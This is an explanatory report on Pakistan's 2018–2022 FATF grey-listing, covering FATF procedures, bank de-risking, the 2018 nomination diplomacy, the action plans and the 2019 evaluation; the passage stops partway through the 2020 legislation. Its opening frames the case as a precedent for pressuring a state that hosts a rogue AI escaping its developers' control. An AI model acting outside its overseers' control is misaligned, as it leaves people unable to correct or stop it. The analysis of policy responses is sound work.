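# Pakistan's 2018–2022 FATF grey-listing as financial pressure over militant groups

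## What is the FATF, and what does its grey list do to a country?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. From June 2018 to October 2022 it kept Pakistan on its public list of countries under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. To get off the list, Pakistan had to complete 34 tasks, which the FATF calls action items. Many were routine financial regulation measures, but the last concerned the far more sensitive prosecution of senior leaders of armed groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, including Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group blamed for the 2008 attack on Mumbai.

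Pakistan's grey-listing is relevant to how outsiders can influence a host state, meaning a state that knowingly lets a dangerous actor operate from its territory or facilities. Pakistan hosted armed groups. A government might one day host a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own course outside the control of its developers and operators. This has not yet happened, but Pakistan's four years on the list are one precedent for reasoning about it.

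### A task force without a treaty

Ministers of the founding members set up the FATF in 1989. It remained formally temporary until 2020, when FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) made it open-ended. It first worked on money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds, and now also covers terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Terrorist financing means raising, moving or providing funds for terrorists or terrorist groups, whether or not the money pays for an attack. In Pakistan, for example, a donation towards a banned group's ambulances can count as terrorist financing, even if the donor earned the money honestly and nobody bought a weapon with it.

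The FATF has a small membership. Its 2018–2019 annual report lists 36 countries and two regional organisations, after Israel and Saudi Arabia had joined, and a FATF explainer (2025) gives a total of 40 member jurisdictions. The United States, China and India are members, as is Russia, though its membership is suspended. Pakistan is not a member, so it has no seat of its own in the assembly that decides its case. It belongs to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), one of nine regional bodies that evaluate their own members against the FATF's standards.

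That assembly, the Plenary, meets at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October, and decides by consensus. A smaller regional panel of reviewers, the Joint Group, prepares the decisions on each country under review. Under the procedures for the newest round of evaluations (FATF, 2022), once the panel's members agree on a proposal, the Plenary needs a consensus to change it. If the panel splits, the Plenary takes up the dispute. If the Plenary cannot agree either, a country under review stays under review, a contested grade keeps its earlier value, and the previous public statement remains in force. A split can therefore protect a country from a harsher listing or delay its release. These procedures date from April 2022, nearly four years after Pakistan's listing, so they show how the body works but may differ from the rules in force in 2018.

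*Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* (2015), a legal commentary published by Oxford University Press, notes that the FATF has no binding founding instrument and describes its acts as "mere recommendations". A government that ignores them does not break any international agreement with the FATF.

Governments change their laws to meet the FATF Recommendations. Members have committed to implementing these standards and to undergoing published peer reviews, and regional bodies extend the same commitments to most of the world's other financial systems. The IMF and the World Bank include the Recommendations among the 12 sets of standards and codes they use in reporting on countries. The list adds to this pressure, and FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* says that public warnings press countries to fix their deficiencies "in order to maintain their position in the global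 economy".

### From evaluation to delisting

The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries examine a country's defences against illicit finance and publish their findings. They grade technical compliance with 40 Recommendations, which is whether the necessary laws, regulations and institutions exist. They also grade effectiveness, which is whether those measures achieve results, on 11 "Immediate Outcomes". If a parliament passes a flawless law on freezing terrorist assets but no official ever freezes an account under it, the country earns a good technical grade but should earn a poor one for effectiveness.

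A country goes to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF's committee for problem cases, if its grades meet any of several numerical thresholds. Failing or near-failing technical grades on 20 or more Recommendations are enough. So are such grades on three of six core Recommendations, which cover the criminal offences of money laundering and terrorist financing, targeted financial sanctions (freezing the assets of named persons and groups and denying them funds), customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. A country can also be sent there for weak effectiveness, if it gets low grades on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate grades on nine with at least two of them low. The 2022 procedures tightened the first threshold from 20 Recommendations to 15, and the FATF amended those procedures again in June 2026.

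A country can also come under review for listing without a bad evaluation, if a member or one of the regional bodies nominates it because of a specific money-laundering or terrorist-financing risk. Nomination leaves much more room for political judgement than counting grades does, although under the 2022 procedures the nominating delegation should have direct and specific knowledge and provide supporting material such as concrete cases. Nomination is also quicker. A country referred because of its evaluation gets a year of observation to fix the problems before any public listing, but under the 2022 procedures a nominated country does not.

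If a country makes too little progress during the observation year, the Joint Group consults it and drafts an action plan setting out what it must do and by when. The government then makes what the FATF calls a high-level political commitment to carry out the plan, and the FATF adds the country to the grey list. Formally, a grey-listed country has agreed to its own programme, though it could face something worse if it refused. The process can be slow. Iraq's evaluators adopted their report in November 2024, and the country joined the grey list in June 2026.

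From there the country reports to the Joint Group, which meets three times a year, and after each Plenary the FATF publishes what the country still has to do. Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the later stages fairly smoothly. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the FATF listed the country on 25 October 2024 over weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. On 19 June 2026 the FATF found that it had substantially completed its plan. That finding allows an on-site visit, in which a team of experts verifies that the reforms are under way and likely to last, and that political commitment to them continues. After a successful visit, the Plenary removed Côte d'Ivoire from the list on 30 October.

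After delisting, the regional body takes over the monitoring. The FATF then has considerably less leverage over the country, because the public warning is gone and the next full evaluation may be years away. It keeps some leverage because the 2022 procedures allow any delegation to nominate a country that has substantially backtracked.

### The grey list and the black list

The FATF's other public list, "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", is commonly called the black list. The two lists differ most in what the FATF asks other countries to do. For grey-listed countries, FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) states that the FATF "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures", which are the extra checks that banks make on customers and transactions they rate as higher risk. The FATF asks governments only to consider its findings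 in their own risk analysis, and adds that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

FATF's black list, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026), "urges all jurisdictions to apply enhanced due diligence" to their dealings with the listed countries, and in the most serious cases it also calls for countermeasures. Those against North Korea include ending correspondent relationships with its banks and closing their branches abroad. Those against Iran include refusing to let its financial institutions open subsidiaries, branches or offices abroad, and barring banks from new correspondent relationships in Iran. Myanmar is subject only to enhanced due diligence.

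A grey-listed country that misses its deadlines moves to the black list only if the FATF Plenary decides to move it. The Plenary decides by consensus, which leaves room for diplomacy. Haiti committed to its plan in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. By June 2026 every deadline in both plans had expired, and both countries were still on the grey list. Myanmar's plan expired in September 2021 with most of its items unaddressed, and the FATF moved it to the black list in October 2022, the same month it removed Pakistan from the grey list. Iran's plan expired in January 2018, but the FATF did not call for full countermeasures until February 2020.

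The most recent Plenary, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2026, left the black list at those three countries. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026), an agency report of the official outcomes, records four removals from the grey list: Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. There were no additions. That leaves 18 jurisdictions under increased monitoring:

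- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- **Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- **Europe and the Americas:** Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Haiti, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands

Pakistan, which the FATF had also monitored before 2018, is on neither the grey list nor the black list. The FATF warned Vietnam that it will consider next steps unless Vietnam makes tangible improvements by the next meeting. The FATF can extend such deadlines. In June it gave Myanmar until October 2026 to make further progress or face possible countermeasures. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that after the October meeting the deadline was February 2027.

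### How a listing reaches a bank account

Grey-listing affects a country through banks' decisions and the national laws that govern banks. The listing itself does not freeze assets or ban trade.

Those laws generally require a bank to assess the risk of each customer and relationship, and to check the riskier ones more closely. The customer's country is one factor, and national regulators draw firms' attention to the FATF's list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to consider grey-listing in their risk assessments, while acknowledging that the FATF does not call for enhanced checks. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that administers the anti-money-laundering rules, alerted financial institutions to the October changes. National Law Review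 advises American banks that grey-listing alone does not require them to apply enhanced due diligence to every customer with a link to the country, and that delisting does not entitle them to relax their checks automatically.

Correspondent banks are the part of the system most sensitive to a grey-listing. Few banks have branches everywhere, so a bank that makes or receives payments abroad keeps an account with a foreign bank, its correspondent, which passes the money along. A Pakistani bank that handles dollars will typically hold them with a large bank in New York. American rules require that correspondent to assess the Pakistani bank's business, the purpose of the account and the activity it expects to see there. It must also assess the quality of anti-money-laundering supervision in Pakistan, and a grey-listing is clear adverse evidence on that point.

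In a hypothetical but ordinary transaction during Pakistan's years on the list, a towel maker in Faisalabad ships a container to a retailer in Ohio, and the retailer tells its bank to pay $80,000. The bank's software checks the names on the payment against lists of sanctioned persons. The towel maker passes this check, which is unrelated to the grey list. The money then goes to the correspondent bank in New York where the towel maker's Karachi bank keeps its dollar account.

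Pakistan's listing has raised the correspondent's risk rating for the Karachi bank, so its monitoring system may flag smaller or less unusual payments than it otherwise would. Suppose it flags this one. An analyst holds the payment and asks the Karachi bank for the invoice, the shipping documents and perhaps the names of the towel company's owners. The bank collects the papers from the exporter and sends them on. The analyst finds nothing wrong and releases the money, and the Karachi bank credits the exporter in rupees some days late. Meanwhile, the exporter has had to pay wages and a yarn supplier, and may have borrowed to do so.

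Everyone in this chain has taken a reasonable precaution under domestic law, without an order from the FATF. On most days the towel maker's payment might well have gone through without a question. The harm builds up as these precautions are repeated across thousands of exporters and families who receive money from relatives abroad. It can also come all at once. When the correspondent next reviews the Karachi bank's account, it will compare the fees it earns with the expense of the extra checks and the penalty it would face for missing a criminal payment. If the account no longer looks worthwhile, the correspondent can raise its charges or close the account. If it closes the account, the Karachi bank must route its dollars through another institution, which will charge its own fees and make its own checks.

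Bankers call this kind of wholesale retreat de-risking. The FATF says its standards do not envisage it, and the American authorities caution against it. But a bank may still find it cheaper to leave a market than to distinguish good customers from bad, and it does not need official approval to leave.

Lenders and investors may likewise see a listing as a sign of weak institutions in the country as a whole, or worry that the country will be blacklisted next, and ask for a higher return. This effect is harder to observe than a delayed payment, because grey-listed countries often have other problems that would raise their borrowing costs anyway. allAfrica's report on Côte d'Ivoire's removal from the grey list cautions that delisting guarantees neither cheaper borrowing nor more foreign capital. Those who have tried to measure Pakistan's losses disagree about their size.

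Grey-listing is an indirect way to change a state's conduct towards armed groups. Its first effects fall on towel makers, importers and the finance ministry, whereas targeted sanctions fall on the general or militant commander responsible. Grey-listing can influence the people who decide security policy only if those costs, or the fear of larger ones, eventually reach them.

### The UN resolutions and the groups

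The UN Security Council already required Pakistan to do part of what the FATF asked. Resolution 1267, adopted in 1999 against the Taliban and later extended to al-Qaida and its associates, created a list of people and groups. Every state must freeze their assets, deny them funds and arms, and bar them from travel. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to make terrorist financing a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It has no UN list of names, so in practice each state needs its own procedure for deciding who the terrorists are. The FATF built both sets of obligations into its standards and has a mandate to assess how well countries carry them out. In Pakistan's case, it could add a timetable with graded tasks and a public penalty for failure.

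Lashkar-e-Taiba (LeT) is the Pakistan-based armed group that Hafiz Saeed co-founded. It fought Indian rule in Kashmir for years before the Mumbai attack of November 2008, in which ten gunmen killed 166 people. Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi was LeT's chief of operations. After Pakistan banned LeT in 2002, its network kept operating openly through Jamaat-ud-Dawa (JuD), a religious organisation that Saeed led, and later through the Falah-e-Insaniat Foundation (FIF), a charity that ran ambulances and disaster relief. The Security Council lists both as aliases of LeT. Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM) is a separate group that Masood Azhar founded in 2000, shortly after India released him from prison in exchange for the passengers of a hijacked airliner. The Council put JeM on the 1267 list in 2001 but added Azhar only in May 2019, almost a year after the FATF placed Pakistan on the grey list.

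## Why was Pakistan listed in 2018, and why was it never blacklisted?

The FATF publicly warned banks about Pakistan on 28 February 2008, ten years before the 2018 listing and nine months before the Mumbai attack. Its statement credited Pakistan with progress on a money-laundering law but said that the remaining gaps left the international financial system vulnerable (FATF, 2008). The concern then was missing laws, but by 2018 the argument was about why Hafiz Saeed's organisations could still raise money openly despite UN sanctions.

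### The earlier listings

Press accounts usually say Pakistan was grey-listed twice before 2018, first from 2008 until 2009 or 2010, depending on the account, and again from 2012 to 2015.

The FATF's own documents rule out 2009. In February 2010 the FATF (2010) still named Pakistan among countries with known deficiencies that "remain to be addressed". Pakistan's money-laundering law was then only an ordinance, a decree that the president can issue when parliament is not sitting and that lapses after a fixed period. The ordinance was due to expire on 26 March, and the FATF wanted a permanent law in its place.

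Pakistan enacted one, and in June 2010 the FATF (2010) dropped the country from its Public Statement, the sterner of the two documents it then issued. On the same day it added Pakistan to the milder document, the forerunner of today's grey list. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2010) sets out the five-part action plan that Pakistan had just accepted, which included freezing terrorist assets, regulating money-transfer businesses and controlling cash at the border. June 2010 is therefore the better end date for the first listing, although Pakistan remained under monitoring. A notice to firms from the British Virgin Islands Financial Services Commission shows Pakistan still in the milder document a year later.

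The 2012 "listing" was therefore an escalation against a country already working through a plan. In February 2012 the FATF (2012) returned Pakistan to the Public Statement for insufficient progress, along with 14 other countries, including Turkey. Pakistan still needed legislation on the terrorist-financing offence and on freezing and confiscating terrorists' assets. The FATF asked its members to consider the risks of dealing with these 15 countries, a less severe measure than the countermeasures that applied to Iran and North Korea.

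Pakistan then amended its anti-terrorism law. FATF's *Public statement june 2014* (2014) records that Pakistan returned to the milder document because it had substantially addressed its plan, and the FATF removed it from that document in February 2015. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2015) credits Pakistan with having "established the legal and regulatory framework" that the plan required, and says that it will keep working with the APG on its remaining problems, "in particular, fully implementing UNSC Resolution 1267". The FATF therefore released Pakistan because its laws were in place, while recording that it had not yet fully implemented the sanctions on LeT and its aliases.

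### From Buenos Aires to a nomination

Pakistani officials told Rana (*Pakistan to go on FATF terror financing list in June*, 2018) that the FATF had released Pakistan from the grey list in 2015 in return for its agreement to act against LeT, JuD and FIF. They said Pakistan had finished some of those actions only about two months before the February 2018 meeting. If so, those actions took nearly three years.

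According to Law360's *Adding Pakistan to 'Gray List' Has Important Consequences* (2018), a law firm's chronology of the case, FATF members raised Pakistan's record repeatedly during 2017, and the FATF asked the country to do more to freeze the assets of organisations that Saeed controlled. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported from unnamed sources that the APG had already found Pakistan's measures inadequate in 2016, and that Pakistan then used Chinese help to get a better result within the APG.

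According to ThePrint, at the FATF's November 2017 meeting in Buenos Aires the APG suggested leaving Pakistan alone until its next full evaluation, in 2019. India objected that the country had done too little to earn a two-year reprieve, and asked that Pakistan report every 90 days to the International Co-operation Review Group. China resisted, and Pakistan only had to report to the next plenary on what it had done about LeT, JuD and FIF.

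In January 2018 the State Department suspended hundreds of millions of dollars in military aid to Pakistan, saying the country had not stopped terrorist organisations from using its territory as a safe haven. Law360 reports that the United States moved on 20 January to have the FATF list Pakistan, and that Britain, France and Germany then backed the motion. Pakistani newspapers instead describe a joint American and British nomination that France and Germany joined. According to Dawn, a leading Pakistani daily, Pakistan was accused of letting JuD and FIF operate and of leaving Saeed free to hold rallies and raise funds.

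### The ordinance of February 2018

Pakistan's government tried to remove the main charge before the plenary opened on 18 February. It faced a legal gap because the Security Council had put JuD and FIF on the UN's list of terrorist groups, but Pakistan had not put them on its own, separate list of banned organisations.

On 9 February the president issued a decree to close that gap. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Anti-Terrorism (Amendment) Ordinance, 2018* (2018) adds one short clause to the Anti-Terrorism Act's section on banning organisations, making a UN listing a ground for a ban. Business Recorder's *President promulgates Anti-terrorism (Amendment) Ordinance, 2018* (2018) prints a fuller text that also amends a companion section, and Dawn reported that the change covered individuals as well as groups. Another Dawn report said that the bans on JuD and FIF were a major effect of the decree,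 and that it ended an "old discrepancy" between the two lists. The corporate regulator then issued a notice forbidding UN-listed organisations to collect donations, according to Newsline's *One Step Forward, Two Back*.

The timing weakened the gesture, because the government had left the discrepancy in place for years and ended it nine days before a meeting at which it expected punishment. It had also used an ordinance, the same kind of temporary measure that had worried the FATF in 2010, with a similar result. The News' *Do more by May 2019* (2019) reports that the ordinance later ceased to have effect and that the government reinstated the ban on JuD and FIF on 21 February 2019. The FATF issued its next statement on Pakistan the following day.

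### Two discussions in Paris

The motion first came up on Tuesday 20 February 2018. Rana's officials said some delegations complained that nobody had analysed Pakistan's latest measures. Miftah Ismail, the prime minister's adviser on finance, offered to submit a report on them, and Japan agreed that the FATF should decide on the evidence. The officials believed that the review group had accepted this. Around midnight the foreign minister, Khawaja Asif, announced the result on Twitter from Moscow. He wrote that there was "no consensus for nominating Pakistan" and that a three-month pause and a new APG report had been proposed, and he thanked the "friends who helped".

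The FATF keeps its deliberations confidential until it publishes the outcome, as Daily Times (2018) noted in its report on the tweet. ThePrint's sources say the American delegation used Asif's announcement as proof that Pakistan did not take the FATF or its rules seriously, and reopened the question. A top Pakistani official told Dawn that the United States obtained a second vote on Thursday night, and that China and Saudi Arabia, which had opposed the motion on Tuesday, stayed silent this time. Only Turkey still objected, and the motion passed.

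The FATF's public statement on Friday did not mention Pakistan, so for some hours Pakistanis could not tell whether their country would be grey-listed. Ismail confirmed on television that evening that it would be. The listing would begin in June, after Pakistan and the FATF had agreed on an action plan.

Three parts of this story come from named officials: Asif's tweet, Ismail's confirmation, and a message from the interior minister, Ahsan Iqbal, thanking Turkey for standing with Pakistan "against all odds". The lists of countries that objected come from anonymous sources, and they differ. The earliest report, in the Pakistani daily The Express Tribune, named China, Turkey and Russia. According to Dawn, The Wall Street Journal named China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. ThePrint named the Gulf Cooperation Council instead of Saudi Arabia, and reported that all three objectors, including Turkey,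 eventually gave way. The Saudi and Gulf versions are probably the same claim, because Saudi Arabia acted through the Council, which has its own FATF seat, until it became a full member in 2019. Russia appears only in the earliest report, and its inclusion looks like a mistake.

Explanations for the shift are even less certain. Pakistan had worked hard for the Gulf vote, and Dawn links that effort to Pakistan's announcement that month of a troop deployment to Saudi Arabia. Rana's officials claimed that when the Gulf delegate raised a hand to speak, the American representative hurried over and asked the delegate not to. ThePrint says that Indian diplomats promised China support for a larger role in the FATF. China won the FATF vice-presidency on 23 February, and The Express Tribune's *India congratulates China on its election as vice-president of FATF* (2018) reports that India's foreign ministry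 congratulated it two days later without confirming any exchange. The congratulations are weak evidence of a deal because governments routinely congratulate each other on such things, though The Wire's *Explained* treats them as adding to the suspicion of one. ThePrint's article also contains at least one clear error, calling FIF a front for Jaish-e-Mohammed.

### How many objections stop a listing?

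The FATF decides by consensus, although newspapers describe votes. In practice, a delegation that stays silent counts as supporting a proposal, and a lone objector can apparently be overridden, as Turkey was. ThePrint says it takes three objections to block a proposal. Law360 implies that two are enough, because it reports that the motion needed the support of two of Pakistan's three defenders.

Whether it took two objections or three to block the motion affects how much China's reversal mattered. The Wire reports that Saudi Arabia changed sides first, which left only China and Turkey opposed. If two objections were enough, China could still have blocked the motion and chose not to. If three were needed, the motion would have passed anyway, so China gave up nothing by dropping its objection and would not have needed a reward from India to do so.

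Consensus also made Pakistan's grey-listing very stable after June 2018. Pakistan's friends had failed to hold together to prevent the listing, but now they had to hold together only to keep it off the black list. Its critics could likewise block its removal from the grey list, which also required consensus. A country with two or three reliable friends and two or three determined opponents can therefore stay grey-listed for a long time.

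Pakistan had little room to refuse the action plan. Dawn warned in February that the country could be blacklisted alongside Iran and North Korea if it failed to agree on one. The unnamed officials who told Rana that Islamabad might stop cooperating with an unjust body faced the same threat. The Press Information Department (2018), the government's press office, says Pakistan sent the FATF its letter of commitment on 22 June and its delegation then met several members separately to seek their support. Dawn's *FATF notifies action plan Pakistan must implement after placement on grey list* reports that the listing took effect on 28 June. FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2018) announced it the next day.

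### The warning of October 2019

By June 2019, Pakistan had missed deadlines in January and May. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *FATF tells Pakistan to complete action plan by October* (2019) quotes the FATF's warning that if Pakistan did not complete the plan by October, the FATF would "decide the next step at that time for insufficient progress".

Much of the plan was still unfinished in October 2019. The FATF gave Pakistan until February 2020 and, according to Dawn, warned that without "significant and sustainable progress" across the whole plan, "the FATF will take action". The FATF's president, Xiangmin Liu, said blacklisting was a possible next step. Liu was Chinese and held the presidency following China's term as vice-president. China had perhaps the strongest reasons of any country to prevent Pakistan's blacklisting.

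Some of those reasons were financial. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Terrorist Financing* reports that Pakistan owed China $6.7 billion in commercial loans, due by June 2022. China was also building the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor, a programme of roads, power stations and ports worth about $60 billion. New projects depended on guarantees from the Pakistani state, which lenders would have been less willing to accept if Pakistan were blacklisted. Narendra Modi and Xi Jinping met in India on the eve of the October meeting, but according to the Institute, their summit did not change China's position.

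In February 2020 the FATF kept Pakistan on the grey list and gave it more time. A news report in Small Wars Journal credits China, Malaysia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia with keeping Pakistan off the blacklist. This coalition was stronger than the one that had collapsed in Paris two years earlier, because all four countries were now FATF members in their own right. Accounts differ on how many members it takes to block a blacklisting, but Pakistan could have lost the support of one of the four, and perhaps two, and still avoided it.

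China's role, unusually for this episode, is on the public record. Pakistan's finance adviser, Abdul Hafeez Shaikh, thanked Beijing for its "massive support in the FATF meetings", according to The Express Tribune's *FATF ‘recognises Pakistan’s efforts’ to fulfil action plan*. China's foreign ministry tweeted that most FATF members had recognised Pakistan's "enormous efforts", and Business Recorder's *Pakistan's ‘enormous efforts’ recognized by FATF majority, says China* (2020) reported the tweet before the FATF had announced its decision. Asif's 2018 tweet had been similarly indiscreet.

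Business Recorder, a Pakistani paper, cites unspecified reports that India tried to have Pakistan blacklisted in February 2020 and that no other country supported it. No named delegate confirms this. If the reports are true, even the United States, which had led the drive for the grey-listing, was unwilling to support blacklisting at that point.

Pakistan's friends were only part of the reason it avoided the blacklist. The FATF is often patient with countries that have no such friends, including Haiti and Cameroon. Myanmar, which it did blacklist, had left most of its plan unaddressed. Pakistan was late but making progress, which the FATF acknowledged in several areas in its February 2020 statement, and some delegations may have thought that enough reason to wait. The coalition made a blacklisting close to impossible, but because of Pakistan's progress, most members probably never had to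 find out whether they could get one past it.

### A technical body or a political weapon?

Pakistan has always maintained that the listing was political, and it has a serious case.

In February 2018 Pakistan was already undergoing its mutual evaluation, the usual first step towards a listing. The nomination bypassed this process. If the FATF had waited for the results, Pakistan could have expected the customary year to fix the problems. The Foreign Office spokesman, Mohammad Faisal, called the procedure "unprecedented and in clear violation of established rules/practices of FATF". He added that Pakistan had dealt with most of the American concerns by 2015, when the FATF removed it from the list.

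By Pakistan's account, the review group in Paris agreed on Tuesday to wait for evidence, but by Thursday the plenary had decided to list the country without it. No new finding about Pakistan's banks or charities is known to have emerged in those two days. The change was diplomatic, and it was led by the United States, which had just cut off Pakistan's military aid for closely related reasons. India, Pakistan's main adversary, took part as a member of the FATF, to which Pakistan did not belong. Law360, which has no evident stake in the dispute, calls the United States the "driving force" behind the decision and describes the FATF as a political organisation.

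The members also seemed to apply their standards unevenly. Sahar Khan, a researcher at the Cato Institute, argued at the time that listing Pakistan did not address what she called the region's bigger problem, Saudi Arabia's funding of terrorism. The FATF admitted Saudi Arabia as a full member the following year.

The deficiencies were nonetheless real and documented. When the FATF announced Pakistan's release in 2015, it told the country to implement Resolution 1267 fully. Three years later, the government needed an emergency decree to ban JuD and FIF domestically, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it had already dealt with most of the problem. Khan, despite her doubts about the listing, wrote that LeT and its affiliates were still at large, in breach of the conditions for Pakistan's earlier removal. Even the officials who complained to Rana conceded that the courts were convicting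 terrorists without fining them for terrorist financing. The grades in the APG's evaluation, published in October 2019, were poor enough to have brought Pakistan under review without any nomination.

The charge that the Americans broke procedure is harder to judge. The 2022 procedures allow nominations, but the 2018 rules may have been different, and Pakistan's officials did not identify the rule they said was broken. Their account of a promise withdrawn between Tuesday and Thursday is plausible and fits Asif's tweet, but it comes only from anonymous officials on one side.

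On this evidence, Pakistan's own conduct gave the FATF grounds for listing the country, but politics decided when the FATF took up the case and how hard it pressed. Few of the many countries with weak controls on terrorist financing have the United States and India both working to get them listed. But the events of 2019 and 2020 show that Washington and New Delhi did not control the FATF. Pakistan stayed on the grey list even though it had missed its deadlines, the FATF's president had publicly raised the possibility of blacklisting, and India reportedly wanted it blacklisted.

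## What did the action plans require, and how was progress graded?

The action plan that Pakistan accepted in June 2018 had a deadline of October 2019, about sixteen months later, but Pakistan took four years to complete it. During that time the FATF added a second, shorter plan, which Pakistan finished early. The two plans had 34 action items in total.

The FATF published only a summary of the first plan, with ten headings and no count of the tasks under them. Early press reports put the number at 26. The FATF's statements from October 2019 on give 27 and do not explain the extra task.

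### The ten headings of June 2018

Nine of the ten headings in the FATF announcement begin with the word "demonstrating". Pakistan had got off the list in 2015 by putting the right laws in place. Under the new wording, laws alone would not be enough. The FATF did not define "demonstrating", but in the same document it told Sri Lanka to keep providing "case studies and statistics" to demonstrate that its officials could find out who owned a company. Pakistan's reviewers probably expected similar evidence: totals of inspections, prosecutions and frozen assets, and individual cases that they could follow from the first tip-off to sentencing.

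The plan first required Pakistan to produce a sound assessment of its terrorist-financing risk, and regulators to match their supervision to that risk. Regulators also had to penalise institutions that broke the rules and show that the penalties improved compliance. Federal and provincial authorities had to coordinate better, the only requirement whose heading did not include the word "demonstrating". Pakistan's first attempt at the risk assessment failed. In June 2019 the FATF acknowledged a new addendum on terrorist financing but found that it did not show a proper understanding of the risk from money crossing Pakistan's borders. On supervision, good evidence might have been the central bank's inspection report on a weak bank, a record of the fine that followed, and a second inspection a year later that found the fault repaired.

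Two headings dealt with money that moves outside the banks. Much of it moves by hawala, which Pakistanis also call hundi. A driver in Dubai hands dirhams to a broker, the broker messages a partner in Peshawar, and the partner pays the driver's family in rupees. The brokers settle up later, and no bank has a record of the payment. A donor to a banned group can send money the same way. Pakistan had to show that its agencies were working together to find illegal dealers and act against them. It also had to identify cash couriers and control the movement of currency across its borders. In February 2020 the FATF specified that those controls should work at all ports of entry and carry penalties that deter offenders.

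The plan required police to investigate "the widest range" of terrorist financing, and prosecutors to pursue designated people and groups and anyone acting for them. Sentences had to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a stock phrase in FATF documents. Pakistan also had to give prosecutors and judges more training and support. Convicting a man for collecting donations outside a mosque would have counted for little if the organiser who took the money went free, or if the collector paid a small fine and started collecting again.

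The remaining three headings covered targeted financial sanctions. Pakistan had to freeze the assets, including land and buildings, of everyone designated under Resolutions 1267 and 1373, and stop them from raising more money. It had to punish people who broke those sanctions. It also had to deprive designated persons of the "facilities and services" they owned or controlled. That last requirement fits the way JuD and FIF worked. If officials froze FIF's bank account but left it with its ambulances, the ambulances would keep attracting donations and goodwill. Convincing evidence would therefore have shown who now ran the ambulance station and who paid the drivers.

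### The evaluation of 2019

While Pakistan worked through this plan, the APG completed a mutual evaluation of the country. Assessors visited in October 2018, and the APG adopted their report in Canberra in August 2019, according to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2019). The report describes Pakistan as it was four months after the listing, so it is useful as a baseline for the action plan but shows little about what the plan achieved.

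FATF's *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rated Pakistan compliant with one of the 40 Recommendations, on bank secrecy, and largely compliant with nine. It rated the country only partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. Pakistan's effectiveness was low on ten of the 11 outcomes and moderate on the other, international cooperation.

Pakistan met every numerical threshold for referral to the FATF's review group. It had 30 weak technical grades, and 20 would have been enough. Three of them were on core Recommendations, covering targeted financial sanctions for terrorism, customer checks and the reporting of suspicious transactions.

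The evaluation also shows why the FATF wanted more than legislation. Pakistan was largely compliant on making terrorist financing a crime, but it was not very effective at investigating and prosecuting it. The Express Tribune quotes the assessors' finding that Pakistani authorities identified terrorist-financing cases by several methods "but not via financial intelligence", meaning the reports that banks file on suspicious transactions, which the FATF's standards rely on. Arab News' *Pakistan Finance Ministry says ‘action plan’ set to implement FATF recommendations* reports that the central bank was improving its supervision but imposed low fines. The assessors found no terrorism-related confiscations, despite the danger terrorism posed to the country. They also concluded from the lack of confiscations in money-laundering cases that investigators were not concentrating on tracing the money.

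The government replied that it had made considerable progress since the assessors' visit, including an updated risk assessment and better enforcement of sanctions. The assessors' evidence was old, but the FATF reviewed more recent evidence that same month and found that Pakistan had largely addressed only five of its 27 action items.

Countries can ask for better technical grades between evaluations, and Pakistan did so repeatedly, at first with little success. FATF's *Pakistan's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2020) records one upgrade, for the financial intelligence unit, the office that receives and analyses banks' reports. Pakistan had also sought a better grade for its risk assessment, but the reviewers found too little progress. It also disputed the process, analysis and grade for targeted financial sanctions, the Recommendation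 that bore most directly on LeT and its aliases. According to APG (2020), Pakistan objected so strongly that the reviewers left the subject out of their report and referred it to the next APG plenary.

Pakistan did better in later reviews. APG (2021) lists upgrades dated October 2020, to largely compliant on assessing risk and from non-compliant to largely compliant on customer checks by non-financial businesses such as estate agents and jewellers. The experts who examined Pakistan's next request for upgrades came from China, its main defender in the FATF, and from France and Britain, which had backed its listing.

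None of this changed the grades for effectiveness. The third follow-up report did not cover effectiveness, and the second, also published as APG (2021), still showed ten low outcomes and one moderate. In the same year, the FATF credited Pakistan with 24, and then 26, of 27 tasks that were mostly about effectiveness. The two sets of grades are compatible because the APG's described the situation in October 2018. But the evidence that Pakistan had improved its practice as well as its laws was mainly in the FATF's progress reviews, and the FATF published little more of those than a paragraph or two after each plenary.

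### The laws of 2020

Pakistan passed most of its new legislation between July and September 2020, in time for the October plenary. In July parliament amended the Anti-Terrorism Act and the law through which Pakistan carries out Security Council resolutions. FATF's *Increased monitoring october 2020* (2020) credits Pakistan with changing the Anti-Terrorism Act "to increase the sanctioning authority", meaning stronger powers to impose penalties. In August parliament passed a Mutual Legal Assistance Act, which gave prosecutors a general legal basis to exchange evidence with other countries.

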